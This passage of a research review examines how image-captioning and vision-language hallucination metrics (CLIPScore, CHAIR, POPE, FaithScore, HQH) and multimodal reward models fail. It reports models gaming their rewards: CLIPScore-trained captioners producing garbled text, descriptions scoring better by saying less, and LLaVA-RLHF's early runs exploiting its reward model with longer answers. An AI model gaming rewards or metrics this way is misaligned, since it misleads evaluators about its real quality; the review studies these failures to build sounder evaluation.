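| Negated | 41.4 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
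| Shuffled | 34.3 | 43.1 | 9.2 |

The metrics' 46% failure rate on the wrong answers was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People failed on 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 such pairs. Some of the labels are wrong. When an expert checked 100 of the supposedly wrong answers, about 10 were correct. But if a tenth of the pairs contain two correct sentences, even a perfect metric would fail on only about 5% of all pairs, so labeling errors cannot explain the 46% failure rate.

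These metrics correlated well with human ratings because the older datasets rarely contain such close comparisons. Ahmadi and Agrawal measured the word overlap between correct and incorrect captions on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.725 in their data and 0.224 in Composite, where a wrong caption usually differs from a correct one in most of its words.

In further tests, CLIPScore rose with the number of objects a sentence named and fell only slightly when the words were shuffled. Scores were rescaled within each experiment, so they can't be compared across experiments. Sentences that named one object in the image averaged 0.449, those that named two averaged 0.512, and those that named three averaged 0.561. Shuffling the words of the three-object sentences lowered their average to 0.540, still above that of the correctly ordered two-object sentences. Sentences about large objects also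 scored higher than those about small ones. For one picture, "There is a pizza" scored 0.632 and "There is a knife" scored 0.460, although both were true.

For a picture of a giraffe on brown grass, "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405 and "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736. Over 23,841 such sets, nonsensical sentences that named an object in the image averaged 0.526, while the correct ones averaged 0.501. UMIC, which was trained on damaged captions, scored the correct sentences higher on average. That training did not help it with the real model's errors, which tend to involve something in the picture, such as giving someone's trousers the red of a nearby car.

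CLIPScore did better in a test by Berger and colleagues that used captions from real systems. People had corrected any errors in these captions, and a metric was right if it scored the corrected version higher. CLIPScore was right for 80.8% of pairs, the best result of any single metric, compared with 67.6% for SPICE, 54.3% for CIDEr and 49.8% for BLEU-4, which is about chance. On ordinary captioning errors, then, using the image is a large improvement over counting n-grams. Ahmadi and Agrawal's questions about times, numbers and brands are probably harder for CLIP than most captioning mistakes. Corrections often replace a false detail with a true one, so CLIPScore's sensitivity to coverage may explain part of its success here, as with FOIL.

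### CLIP similarity as a training reward

Hessel and colleagues suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for captioners. CLIPScore is easy to exploit because it rises with every correct object and hardly depends on word order, and the first experiments showed how. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used the self-critical method with CLIPScore in place of CIDEr. The hope was to get more distinctive captions, because models trained on reference captions tend to mention only the most obvious things. The last column shows how often CLIP, given a caption, ranked the right image first among the test images.

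| Trained on | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Right image ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference captions only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9 |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8 |

Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by almost 15 points but did not improve how well the captions fit the images, as measured by CLIP. Training on CLIPScore produced captions that identified their images more often than human captions did (29.5%), but this is not an independent check, because CLIP was used for both the reward and the test. The captions were also garbled; one about parked aeroplanes ends "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) measured an average CLIPScore of 0.782 for human captions of COCO test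 images, well below the 0.860 of the garbled captions.

Cho and colleagues repaired the fluency by adding a small network to CLIP that estimates the probability, g, that a caption is grammatical. It learned from reference captions and from copies in which a program had repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled words. The new reward was

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g

The captions became readable. The one about the aeroplanes now read "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which included the rain that the CIDEr-trained model had missed. But about two thirds of the gain in CLIPScore disappeared.

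In a comparison over 50 images with ten raters each, raters preferred the repaired model's captions to the CIDEr-trained model's 51% of the time and preferred the latter 31% of the time, with the rest ties. The split against the conventionally trained model was closer, at 49% to 42%. The raters also compared how the captions described backgrounds, objects, attributes and relations, but they were not asked whether the captions mentioned things that weren't in the image. The paper's new test set, FineCapEval, again measures recall, by counting how many of the words annotators used for these aspects also appear in the caption. These results therefore don't show whether the repaired model hallucinated more or less than before.

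Two years later, Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, repeated the failure with other captioning models and tried a more general remedy. For each image, their captioner writes five captions, and CLIPScore or PAC-S picks the best. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(best) / p₀(best)) − Σ γᵢ × log(p(otherᵢ) / p₀(otherᵢ))])

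Here p is the probability that the current model gives a caption and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The weights γᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that scored much worse than the best one. The model learns to favour the best caption, while the use of ratios between the two probabilities discourages it from moving far from the original model. As Moratelli and colleagues point out, this is close to how developers train language models on human preferences. The preferences here come from CLIP because captioning had too few human ones.

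With the largest image encoder, self-critical training on CLIPScore reached a CLIPScore of 0.865 and a CIDEr score of 1.1, while the new method reached 0.837 and 82.6. The CIDEr gap alone would be weak evidence that the new method's captions were better, because CIDEr also falls almost to zero for long, fluent captions. PAC-S provides stronger evidence. It is closely related to CLIPScore and built on the same model, yet the new method scored higher on it, at 0.856 against 0.834. The extra CLIPScore from self-critical training therefore did not carry over even to a similar metric.

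Other researchers changed the metric as well as the training method. Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, attribute some of CLIP's faults to the web captions it learned from, which differ in style from image descriptions. Their metric, PAC-S++, fine-tunes CLIP on COCO captions, machine-written captions and generated images. They report that using it as a reward produces richer captions, with fewer repetitions, grammatical errors and hallucinations, than earlier rewards did. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also fine-tunes CLIP on COCO pairs and compares rewards partly on grammar.

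### Learned metrics up to 2025

By 2025, researchers had built metrics in several other ways. Polos was trained on 131,000 human judgments of captions, many from ten captioning systems, so it resembles a reward model except that it also uses references. DENEB extends this approach and focuses on hallucination. HICE-S compares phrases with separate regions of the image. CLAIR uses a language model to rate a caption against the references, without the image. FLEUR (2024) uses a VLM to score the caption against the image and explain the score, making it an early VLM judge.

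The survey by Sarto and colleagues compiles results for these metrics. The correlations below are Kendall's, and versions marked "large" use a bigger CLIP model.

| Metric | Image | References | Flickr 8K | Composite | FOIL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | no | yes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 75.5 |
| CIDEr | no | yes | 0.44 | 0.38 | 85.7 |
| CLAIR | no | yes | 0.48 | 0.61 | 81.4 |
| CLIPScore | yes | no | 0.51 | 0.54 | 87.2 |
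| CLIPScore, large | yes | no | 0.53 | 0.55 | 90.9 |
| HICE-S | yes | no | 0.56 | 0.58 | 93.1 |
| DENEB, large | yes | yes | 0.57 | 0.58 | 95.4 |
| FLEUR | yes | no | 0.53 | 0.64 | 96.8 |

Metrics that agreed better with people were not always better at detecting wrong words. CLAIR correlated far better than CIDEr with human judgments on Composite, but its FOIL accuracy was 4 points lower. SPICE had shown the same pattern years earlier. References also still helped. The large version of PAC-S was wrong on 8.1% of FOIL pairs without references and on 4.7% with them.

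Scores on FOIL have reached 97%, which leaves little room to separate the best metrics, and the errors in its captions are simple. Sarto and colleagues note that newer VLMs distort relationships or invent whole elements, and call for datasets with such errors. Ahmadi and Agrawal add that captions made by swapping words can look unnatural, so a model may recognise them as wrong from the text alone. A high score may therefore partly reflect judgments made without using the image.

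The survey also scored long descriptions by VLMs. When InstructBLIP wrote 43 words on average instead of 10, its CIDEr score fell from 142.2 to 2.8, while its CLIPScore rose from 0.786 to 0.828. Sarto and colleagues conclude that learned metrics remain reliable for long captions. The scores show that these metrics do not drop sharply as CIDEr does, but the comparison has no human ratings of the long captions. A metric that responds to the number of objects mentioned would give the longer captions higher scores even if some of the other details were invented.

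### Why the old metrics persisted

In Berger and colleagues' survey, the five metrics introduced from 2002 to 2016 were used far more than any other in every year from 2015, though alternatives had recently become more common. The average paper has reported four or five metrics since 2019. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (December 2025) still lists the same five as the standard reference-based metrics.

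Their performance does not explain this. Berger and colleagues combined all five metrics into one score, weighted to predict human ratings, but that score's correlation with the overall THumB ratings was only 0.23. CLIPScore alone reached 0.32, and Polos alone reached 0.43. The best result, 0.47, came from a weighted mix of nine old and new metrics.

Berger and colleagues blame the number of alternative metrics, which makes it hard for researchers to keep up and easy to copy the choices of earlier papers. Some strong metrics were also hard to find because they appeared only in the experiments of papers on other topics. One of these, BLIP2Score, had the highest single-metric correlation on THumB, at 0.45. Others were hard to run. Berger and colleagues left out two metrics because they could not obtain a complete implementation, and three more because those metrics depend on a company's closed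 model.

Researchers probably also kept using CIDEr because they could compare a new captioner's score with a decade of published results, whereas CLIPScore changes with the version of CLIP. There was also no obvious successor, since no metric in Sarto and colleagues' survey was best on every dataset. Hessel and colleagues themselves advised reporting CLIPScore together with a text-only metric such as SPICE, because each captured information about human ratings that the other didn't.

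New human ratings could have shown which metrics still worked on new systems, but few researchers collected them carefully. Of the 94 papers in Berger and colleagues' survey that included a human evaluation, 19 reported whether the differences were statistically significant and six reported how well the raters agreed.

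## 2023 to 2026: measuring hallucination in long descriptions

In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues used CHAIR, their count of invented COCO objects, to test captions that averaged about nine words. A VLM may write a hundred words when asked to describe a picture, but CHAIR became the usual hallucination measure for these long descriptions too. Several newer measures began as attempts to fix CHAIR.

### CHAIR on long text

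*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five VLMs with two instructions that mean much the same, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second instruction, LLaVA's captions averaged 91 words instead of 64, and 62.7% of them contained an invented object instead of 32.7%. mPLUG-Owl's captions averaged 99 words instead of 36, and 76.8% contained an invented object instead of 25.4%.

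Part of this increase comes from length alone. If each mentioned object has a 5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a caption that mentions three objects has a 14% chance of including an invented one, and a caption that mentions ten has a 40% chance. The per-caption rate, CHAIRs, therefore partly measures length. The per-object rate, CHAIRi, doesn't have this problem, but LLaVA's still rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. One likely reason is that VLMs describe obvious things first and make more mistakes later, a pattern that *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) cites from earlier research.

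CHAIR also ignores most of a long description, including anything outside its 80 object categories and the colour, number, position and actions of objects within them. Since it never penalises omissions, a model can improve its score by saying less.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a chair at a café table, with an umbrella, a laptop, a cup, a dog and a bicycle. CHAIR recognises all eight of these objects. The table below shows scores for three invented descriptions of the photograph. The last column is F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R), where precision P is the share of mentioned objects that are in the photograph and recall R is the share of the photograph's objects that the description mentions.

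| Description | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Objects covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman sits at a café table under an umbrella, typing on a laptop. A cup and a phone stand beside it, a dog sleeps under her chair and a bicycle leans against the wall." | 1/9 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.94 |
| "A woman sits at a café table." | 0 | 0 | 2 of 8 | 0.40 |
| "An old man stands on a café table." | 0 | 0 | 2 of 8 | 0.40 |

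CHAIR ranks the first description last, even though only the phone in it is invented and it tells a reader who can't see the picture far more than the second does. The third description is almost entirely false but gets a perfect score, because CHAIR counts both "man" and "woman" as "person" and there is a table in the picture.

Some researchers also report F1 to guard against omission. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) compares methods' hallucination rates at similar F1 scores, and *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) uses a weighted version of F1. Using F1 would rank the first description highest, but it still wouldn't separate the second from the third.

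Real models show the same effect. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, changed the prompt "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." On the same images, one version of InstructBLIP then wrote 10 words on average instead of 105, and its CHAIRi fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. A developer who saw only the two scores might conclude that hallucination had fallen by three quarters.

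### Yes/no questions about objects

Li and colleagues' alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces descriptions with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" and compares the model's answers with the image's object labels. The main version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, and half the questions are about objects that aren't there.

The difficulty depends on the choice of absent objects, which can be random, common across the dataset, or likely to appear alongside the objects in the picture. InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of questions correctly with random objects, 81.4% with common ones and 74.4% with likely co-occurring ones. So the tendency that made older captioners add a fork to descriptions of plates also affects yes/no answers.

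POPE removes the influence of description length, and Li and colleagues argue that it is also less sensitive than CHAIR to prompt wording. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 (out of 100) across four versions of the question, while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four captioning prompts. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in the main test. A model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7, since half of its answers are right and it misses no object. LLaVA's F1 was therefore stable mainly because it said "yes" to almost every question.

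Yan and colleagues made the test harder by negating the questions, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" only 2% of the time. Otter's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%, and it still answered "yes" to 80% of the questions. A POPE score can therefore reflect a preference for one answer, or trouble with negation, as well as how well a model recognizes what is in an image.

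Li and colleagues compared POPE with the models' own captions, not with human ratings of descriptions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and five appeared in its captions. This shows that the models were consistent, but a model that mistakes a dog for a cat will make the same mistake in its answers and its captions.

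POPE also doesn't identify which part of a description is wrong, and training on similar questions can raise a model's score. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model on about 160,000 questions of the same form and interprets its higher POPE accuracy as a reduction in hallucination. The method also raised accuracy when the training data came from a different dataset, which is stronger evidence. Neither result shows that the model describes fewer nonexistent objects in free-form text.

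### Matching objects outside the COCO list

ALOHa, which Petryk and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps CHAIR's basic method but drops the fixed list of objects. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, including attributes ("purple shirt"), and does the same for the reference captions. An object detector adds what it finds in the image. A text model then rates how similar the objects' names are, from 0 to 1, and an algorithm pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is that of the worst match:

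ALOHa = lowest similarity between any object in the caption and its match

Naming many objects correctly therefore can't make up for inventing one. The metric ignores objects that the caption marks as uncertain, as in "possibly a frisbee".

Petryk and colleagues compared the metrics on the 400 expert-labelled captions on which CHAIR barely beat the baseline. They measured average precision, which is high when a metric ranks the hallucinated captions ahead of the others. ALOHa scored 48.6, well above CHAIR's 36.9 but barely above RefCLIPScore's 48.4. ALOHa's main advantage over RefCLIPScore is that it can identify the suspect object. It correctly identified a hallucinated object in 20.3% of the captions that contained a hallucination, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Both figures are low partly because the experts' labels were not limited to objects.

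The broader vocabulary made ALOHa less accurate than CHAIR on COCO objects. On FOIL, where every swapped noun comes from the COCO list, CHAIR had an average precision of 92.5 and ALOHa 61.4. On a similar test that Petryk and colleagues built from NoCaps images, CHAIR scored 58.3 and ALOHa 69.5. Because ALOHa matches objects by similarity, it can also miss errors where the wrong object resembles the right one. In one example, it gave a high score to "electric guitar" in a caption when the picture showed an acoustic guitar.

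OpenCHAIR is another open-vocabulary version. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, explains that its images come from an image generator, which allows a wider range of objects than COCO. A language model then judges whether each object in a description is real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026) gives the formula:

OpenCHAIR = hallucinated objects / (hallucinated objects + real objects)

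The calculation excludes both uncertain and omitted objects, so the short café description would get a perfect score here too. *AdaIAT* reports that two existing methods for reducing hallucination lowered this rate but also substantially lowered a measure of language quality.

### Splitting a description into claims

An object list can't detect that a man is sitting rather than standing. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, instead check every factual claim that an answer makes about the image:

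1. ChatGPT separates the parts that describe the image from those that comment or speculate.
2. It breaks the descriptive parts into single claims about objects, colours, counts, relations and other attributes.
3. A model that takes images as input decides whether the picture supports each claim.

FaithScore = supported claims / all claims

"An old man stands on a café table" might yield four claims: there is a man, he is old, there is a table, and he is standing on it. If the image shows a table but no man, a checking model that judges all four correctly accepts only the claim that there is a table, and the score is 0.25.

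The human check used about 180 answers (1,382 sentence parts) by LLaVA and InstructBLIP to questions about COCO images. Annotators marked the descriptive parts, corrected ChatGPT's draft list of claims, and checked each claim against the image. Each answer's human score, from 1 to 5, depended on the share of its claims that were false. The table gives Pearson correlations with these scores for individual answers.

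| Metric | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| METEOR | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.02 |
| CHAIR | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.20 |
| SPICE | 0.20 |
| FaithScore | 0.48 |

This is a direct comparison with human judgments of hallucination, which the older validation studies mostly lacked. CHAIR does no better than CLIPScore or SPICE, although it is the only one of the three designed to detect hallucination. But the comparison favours FaithScore, because the human score is itself a share of false claims and the annotators started from ChatGPT's list. Since FaithScore and the human score share so much by design, a correlation of 0.48 leaves considerable room for error in the automatic steps.

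The checking model accounts for some of that error. On 1,380 claims that all three annotators had labelled, the best checker, LLaVA-1.5, agreed with the majority label 85% of the time. For a description with 20 claims, that would mean about three wrong verdicts. Jing and colleagues then used LLaVA-1.5 to check the answers of six VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 itself, which came first with a score of 0.857. It may well have been the best of the six, but a model that misreads a picture while describing it is likely to misread it again while checking. Although the metric uses the image, it may share the mistakes of the model it evaluates.

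FaithScore doesn't penalise omissions. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting average length alongside the score. InstructBLIP's score fell from 0.895 for answers that mentioned one object to 0.662 for those that mentioned ten, so a model could raise its average by stopping early. Some 2026 work on captions, such as *VCap* and *CCCaption*, accounts for both errors and omissions.

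### Grading by a language model

MMHal-Bench gives each answer a single grade instead of a list of errors. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describes the benchmark as 96 handwritten questions about images, covering eight types of hallucination. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026), GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 6. The grade can reflect any kind of error, including a wrong colour or a false relation. But an average over 96 questions is imprecise. If the grades had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval would extend 0.4 points either way, which could easily exceed the difference between two good models.

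Yan and colleagues found that language models struggle to grade the degree of hallucination consistently. They ran GAVIE, another benchmark of this type, twice with the same questions and different random seeds. LLaVA-1.5-13B came first both times, but only one other model was in the top five in both runs.

Their own benchmark, HQH, gives the grader a narrower task. GPT-4o decides whether the main answer matches the correct one, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image. HQH has 4,000 questions about images, and people reviewed all of them to remove unclear questions and wrong reference answers. The grader receives only text because earlier research had found that language models with detailed image descriptions could judge better than VLMs with the images. Grading therefore depends again on what somebody wrote about the image, although a specific question with a known answer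 leaves less room for omissions than a request for a general description.

Newer graders also agree well with people on narrow tasks. For *PVFH-Bench* (2026), people judged 200 model responses, 50 from each of its four tasks, without seeing Qwen3.5-Flash's labels. They agreed with Qwen3.5-Flash on 95.5% of the responses overall and on at least 92% in every task. In the same check, 95.3% of the benchmark's labels marking an object as present were valid, as were 99.1% of those marking one as absent. These responses concern specific objects, so the result doesn't show that the same model could grade a hundred-word description equally well.

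### Testing the benchmarks

Yan and colleagues compared seven tests on 20 versions of nine open VLMs. They repeated each test with a different random seed, then with reworded questions or prompts, and calculated Pearson correlations between the models' scores. People also judged whether the models' responses to a random subset of items contradicted the image. AMBER appears twice below because it includes both yes/no questions and descriptions scored with CHAIR.

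| Test | How it scores | Repeated | Reworded | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | yes/no accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | open-vocabulary objects | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | grade by GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | grade by GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
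| HQH | answer match and false claims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The yes/no tests look best in the last column and worst in the one before it. People judged the same yes/no answers that the program had scored, so a correlation of 0.96 with human judgments shows that the program scored those answers correctly, but not that the answers predict how much a model will invent in a description. Some of the labels were also wrong. Only 84% of the POPE items that people checked were valid.

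Changes in length distort the description tests most, as the InstructBLIP example showed. OpenCHAIR recognises many more kinds of object than CHAIR, but its scores agree less well with people's judgments here. The two tests used different images, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the formulas. Yan and colleagues attribute both metrics' disagreement with people to errors other than invented objects, which neither metric counts.

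CHAIR's 0.88 is also far above the 0.17 that Jing and colleagues measured. The models, images and rating methods differ, and the 0.88 is based on the averages of whole models, while the 0.17 is based on individual answers. CHAIR may therefore be adequate for ranking models of very different quality but a poor guide to which of two descriptions contains more false statements.

HQH did well on all three measures, but its designers chose those measures and built the benchmark to address the problems they had found. All 20 model versions are from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be lower among today's stronger and more similar models.

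### CHAIR in 2026

Papers published in 2026 still rely on CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it with POPE as the main evidence for a new way of generating text, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 48.3% to 40.4%. *Look Carefully* (2026) also uses both tests. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026), RLAIF-V, a fine-tuned model, has a better CHAIRs than GPT-4V, at 10.5% against 13.6%. CHAIR can't show whether RLAIF-V scored better because it identifies objects more accurately or because it describes less of the image.

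Fieback and colleagues used CHAIR because it labels each object as real or invented, whereas many newer measures score the whole text. They trained a program to detect hallucinated objects from these labels, so the program also learned from any errors in them. Researchers can also compare CHAIR scores with many earlier results, but only if the settings match, and often they don't. Some papers stop descriptions after 140 tokens (words or parts of words), while others allow 512. The method for finding objects also matters. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CHAIRi of 13.9% on one set of COCO images with the standard word list, and 25.6% on Object HalBench, which uses different COCO images and has GPT-3.5 extract the objects.

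*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) uses CHAIR to create preference pairs. A model writes two answers about an image, and an object detector lists what the image contains. The preferred answer is the one with the lower CHAIRi, which is the share of mentioned objects that are not on the list. Training on about 70,000 such pairs makes the preferred answers more likely, and a setting called β limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. If the detector misses a cup, an answer that correctly mentions the cup may be rejected in favour of one that doesn't.

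The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. This benchmark also measures coverage, the share of the image's labelled objects that the model mentions. MFPO and REVERSE are other training methods.

| Version | Answers with an invented object (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 51.7 |
| MFPO | 22.5 | 55.7 |
| Trained on CHAIR, β = 0.5 | 18.4 | 48.7 |
| Trained on CHAIR, β = 0.2 | 14.7 | 46.6 |
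| REVERSE | 10.2 | 26.9 |

REVERSE has the lowest hallucination rate but mentions only about half as many of the image's objects as the original model. Training on CHAIR reduced coverage much less than that, and far less than the CHAIR reward did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, though the version with the weaker limit on change hallucinated less and also covered less. MFPO improved on both measures, so a model can hallucinate less without giving less information, but a table showing only hallucination rates would rank it last among the trained versions.

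Even without a coverage score, a much larger drop in CHAIRs than in CHAIRi can be a sign that descriptions mention fewer objects. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) reports that its method reduced CHAIRs from 53.0% to 15.0% but CHAIRi only from 18.4% to 15.8%. The objects the model mentioned were thus almost as likely to be invented as before. If the errors were independent, these rates would imply that the average description went from about four objects to about one. The remaining errors may instead have become concentrated in fewer descriptions, which would be a real improvement for most readers. The average number of objects per description would show which explanation is right.

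## 2023 to 2026: reward models trained on preferences about images

The preference pairs that Compagnoni and colleagues built with CHAIR could penalise only invented objects, whereas a person comparing two answers can object to any fault, such as a wrong colour or an evasive reply. A reward model trained on many of these choices can score answers that nobody has rated. Developers already used reward models like this to train text-only chatbots, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to a VLM, LLaVA-RLHF.

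### LLaVA-RLHF and the return of reference captions

Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. Each worker saw an image, a conversation about it and two possible replies, and had to choose the reply with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they were equal in this respect. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning on about 72,000 questions to make the VLM's higher-scoring answers more likely.

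Early runs led to reward hacking. The reward model had started out as the same kind of VLM as the one it scored, with the same weaknesses in using images, and it sometimes missed hallucinations. The VLM being trained could also raise its reward by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra facts along with the image, either five COCO reference captions or, for some questions, written explanations of the correct answer. If an answer mentioned a dog and none of the captions did, the reward model could lower the score even if it made poor use of the image. Sun and colleagues also penalized length and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

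The table shows results for the smaller version of the VLM. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, as rated by GPT-4. MMHal-Bench comes from the same paper, and a higher grade means less hallucination.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with extra facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF made the answers look much better overall without reducing hallucination, much as CIDEr training had raised captioning scores without making captions more truthful. The evidence that the remedy worked is weaker, because a difference of 0.3 points over 96 questions could easily be chance. The captions were also introduced together with the penalties, so the effect of the captions alone is unknown. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and one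 of the penalties discouraged long answers.

One of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer shows how hard this is to judge. When asked where a photo was taken, the trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign gave the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only a slogan, "Welcome to Houston, Texas".

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

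The training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score r and that the probability of answer A beating answer B is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change the model most.

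The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer about one image would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 0.8 for an answer about one image doesn't mean the same as 0.8 for an answer about another. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point. Correlation with absolute ratings, the usual check for captioning metrics, is therefore a poor fit for reward models, so researchers report pairwise accuracy instead.

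Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the winner's lead and depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. If the test and training pairs come from the same dataset, any pattern in the wording that predicts the winner in one set will probably predict it in the other.

### Almost the same accuracy without images

Li, Wen and colleagues tested how much such patterns matter on three datasets with different kinds of labels. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V compared answers written by several models. In POVID, the rejected answers are standard answers with injected hallucinations. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter VLM, and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset. They then removed the images during training, testing or both. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

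| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model that never received an image could tell the corrected answer from the original in 85.5% of RLHF-V pairs. The models trained with images lost slightly more accuracy when the images were removed, so they probably used them a little. But their high accuracy is almost no evidence of visual grounding, because a reward model can be nearly as accurate using the answers alone.

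Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tested each model on the other two datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model with a perfect score on POVID did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000.

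A drop on new data doesn't prove that text-only shortcuts are to blame, since GPT-4V and human annotators may simply have preferred different things. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore used the reward models trained without images to split each unfamiliar test set in two. One part held the pairs that the text-only model got right, and the other held the pairs it got wrong. They then measured the standard model, which did receive the images, on both:

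shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

The difference ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 percentage points and averaged 39.5. It would be zero for an evaluator that judged every pair correctly from the image. Some difference would probably appear even without shortcuts, because the pairs one model gets wrong are often hard or mislabelled. Two models with the same starting point and training labels also tend to make the same mistakes. But a difference this large, together with the image-removal results, suggests that the standard models relied mostly on wording.

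### Traces of an injected error

Length is the simplest shortcut. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer long answers would usually pick the wrong one on POVID. But when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so other clues must have remained.

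In POVID, one of these clues comes from how errors are injected into the answers. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a bus, and the standard answer is "The bus is red." An injected hallucination might turn this into "The bus is red, and several people are waiting beside it." This example is invented, but Li, Wen and colleagues describe the same pattern. The false part adds a description the question didn't ask for. If many rejected answers do this, a reward model can learn to penalise unrequested description without checking it against the image. It would then prefer "The bus is blue" to "The bus is red, and there is a tree behind it", even if the picture shows a red bus and a tree.

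Li, Wen and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the two answers in a POVID example. Neither the standard reward model nor the one trained without images gave the correct answer the higher score. Captioning researchers had seen the same problem in 2018, when Cui and colleagues' critic learned to recognise human captions by their rare words, without using the picture.

Cleaning the data by hand is impractical because people can't see all the clues. The proposed repair instead trains two reward models side by side, one with images and one without, and gives each pair a weight in the first model's loss:

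weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with image)

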